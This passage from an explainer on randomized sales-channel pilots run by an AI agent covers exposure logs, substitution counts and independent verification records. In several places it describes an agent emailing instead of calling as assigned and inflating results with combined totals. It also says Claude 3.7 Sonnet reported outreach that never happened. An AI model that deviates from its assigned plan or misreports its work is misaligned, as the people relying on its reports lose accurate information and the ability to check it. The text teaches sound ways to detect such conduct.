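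An agent can create the same error by calling firms that have just replied favourably to an email. In the log, sales would follow calls, much as purchases followed clicks in eBay's records. With random groups, the seller can compare the number of customers in each group without having to decide which contact led to each sale.

The agent also credits the new channel with the familiar channel's sales when it reports only a combined total. In the example with 200 random calls, the phone group won 28 customers, but 16 of them came from emails. An agent that reports "28 customers from 200 calls" implies a conversion rate of 14%, more than twice the true 6%. The seller might then hire phone staff expecting sales that calls alone would not produce.

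### Checking exposure before reading results

All of these errors are easier to catch in a record of contacts than in a report of sales. The record needs one row for each contact, with the firm's name, its assigned channel, the channel that the agent used, the time, the length of any call and whether the clinic heard the pitch. Counting the rows by assigned and actual channel takes seconds. For the agent that phoned a fifth of its list, the count would be:

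| Group | Phoned | Emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 200 | 800 |
| Email | 0 | 1,000 |

The 800 is the number of substitutions, and the zero means that the agent called no one in the email group. To check whether the agent picked the 200 at random, the seller can compare their size, location and past contact with those of the other 800. A large difference suggests that the agent chose them for a reason, but similar averages don't prove that the choice was random.

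This check works best before anyone looks at the sales. A seller who knows that the phone group won 28 customers may accept 200 calls as enough, while one who knows it won none may judge any number of calls too few. She can avoid both biases by setting a minimum in the pilot brief and having a script count the calls without showing her the results. On the figures above, a sensible minimum would be calls to 80% of the list. If fewer than half were called, she would have to treat a result of no difference as weak evidence.

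She should also count the calls early. If the plan is 1,000 calls over ten working days, the log should contain about 200 by the end of day two. If it contains only 12, she still has eight working days to find out why.

The log should come from records the agent doesn't write, such as the phone company's bill, the email server's list of sent messages and the advertising platform's invoices, which are less likely to be wrong. An agent can report outreach that never took place, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the merchandise contest, and it could repeat those claims in a log it writes itself.

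People who deliver a programme also tend to rate their own delivery slightly higher than observers do. *A school-based intervention programme to prevent anxiety and depression among Chinese children* compares facilitators' and observers' records for 145 activities in each of six school grades. In every grade, facilitators counted between one and six more activities as fully delivered than the coordinators who observed them. Across all six grades, facilitators counted 93.6% as fully delivered and coordinators 91.5%. The gap is small because the facilitators did deliver the programme, and an independent count matters much more when they might not have done so.

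Other trials build the check into the delivery system. *A Feasibility and Efficacy Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Preventative Program* describes a plan for tracking participants in an online course on childhood obesity. Log-in codes show whether they open the material, and the recorded date and length of each activity show whether they spend enough time on it. A phone system can also record the date and length of each call, and if it shows two hundred calls of four seconds each, they were probably hang-ups or voicemails.

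Where no automatic record exists, the seller can ring a random sample of the clinics that the agent reports calling. If one in five of the reported calls never happened, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one false report. Clinics forget calls, so she would want to check a surprising answer against the phone bill. Some trials need a person closer to the work. In a field experiment on rehabilitation in the corrections system, Cook and O'Brien found it crucial to keep a member of the research team involved with the state agencies at every step, to make sure that participants got the treatment.

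None of these records will show whether the agent pitched well. An agent could make 1,000 long calls from a poor script and the records would still look fine, so the seller should listen to a few recordings before she blames the channel for poor results.

If the count falls short, the phone remains untested, however many customers the agent won. Phoning the 800 firms that were missed would not repeat the original test, because they have now received the pitch by email, and those that haven't bought are likely to be harder to sell to. The seller could still phone only those 800 and compare them with the email group, which received the same email, but this would measure what a call adds after an email. To find out how well the phone works as a first contact, she needs firms that the agent hasn't yet approached, and a small market may not have another 2,000.
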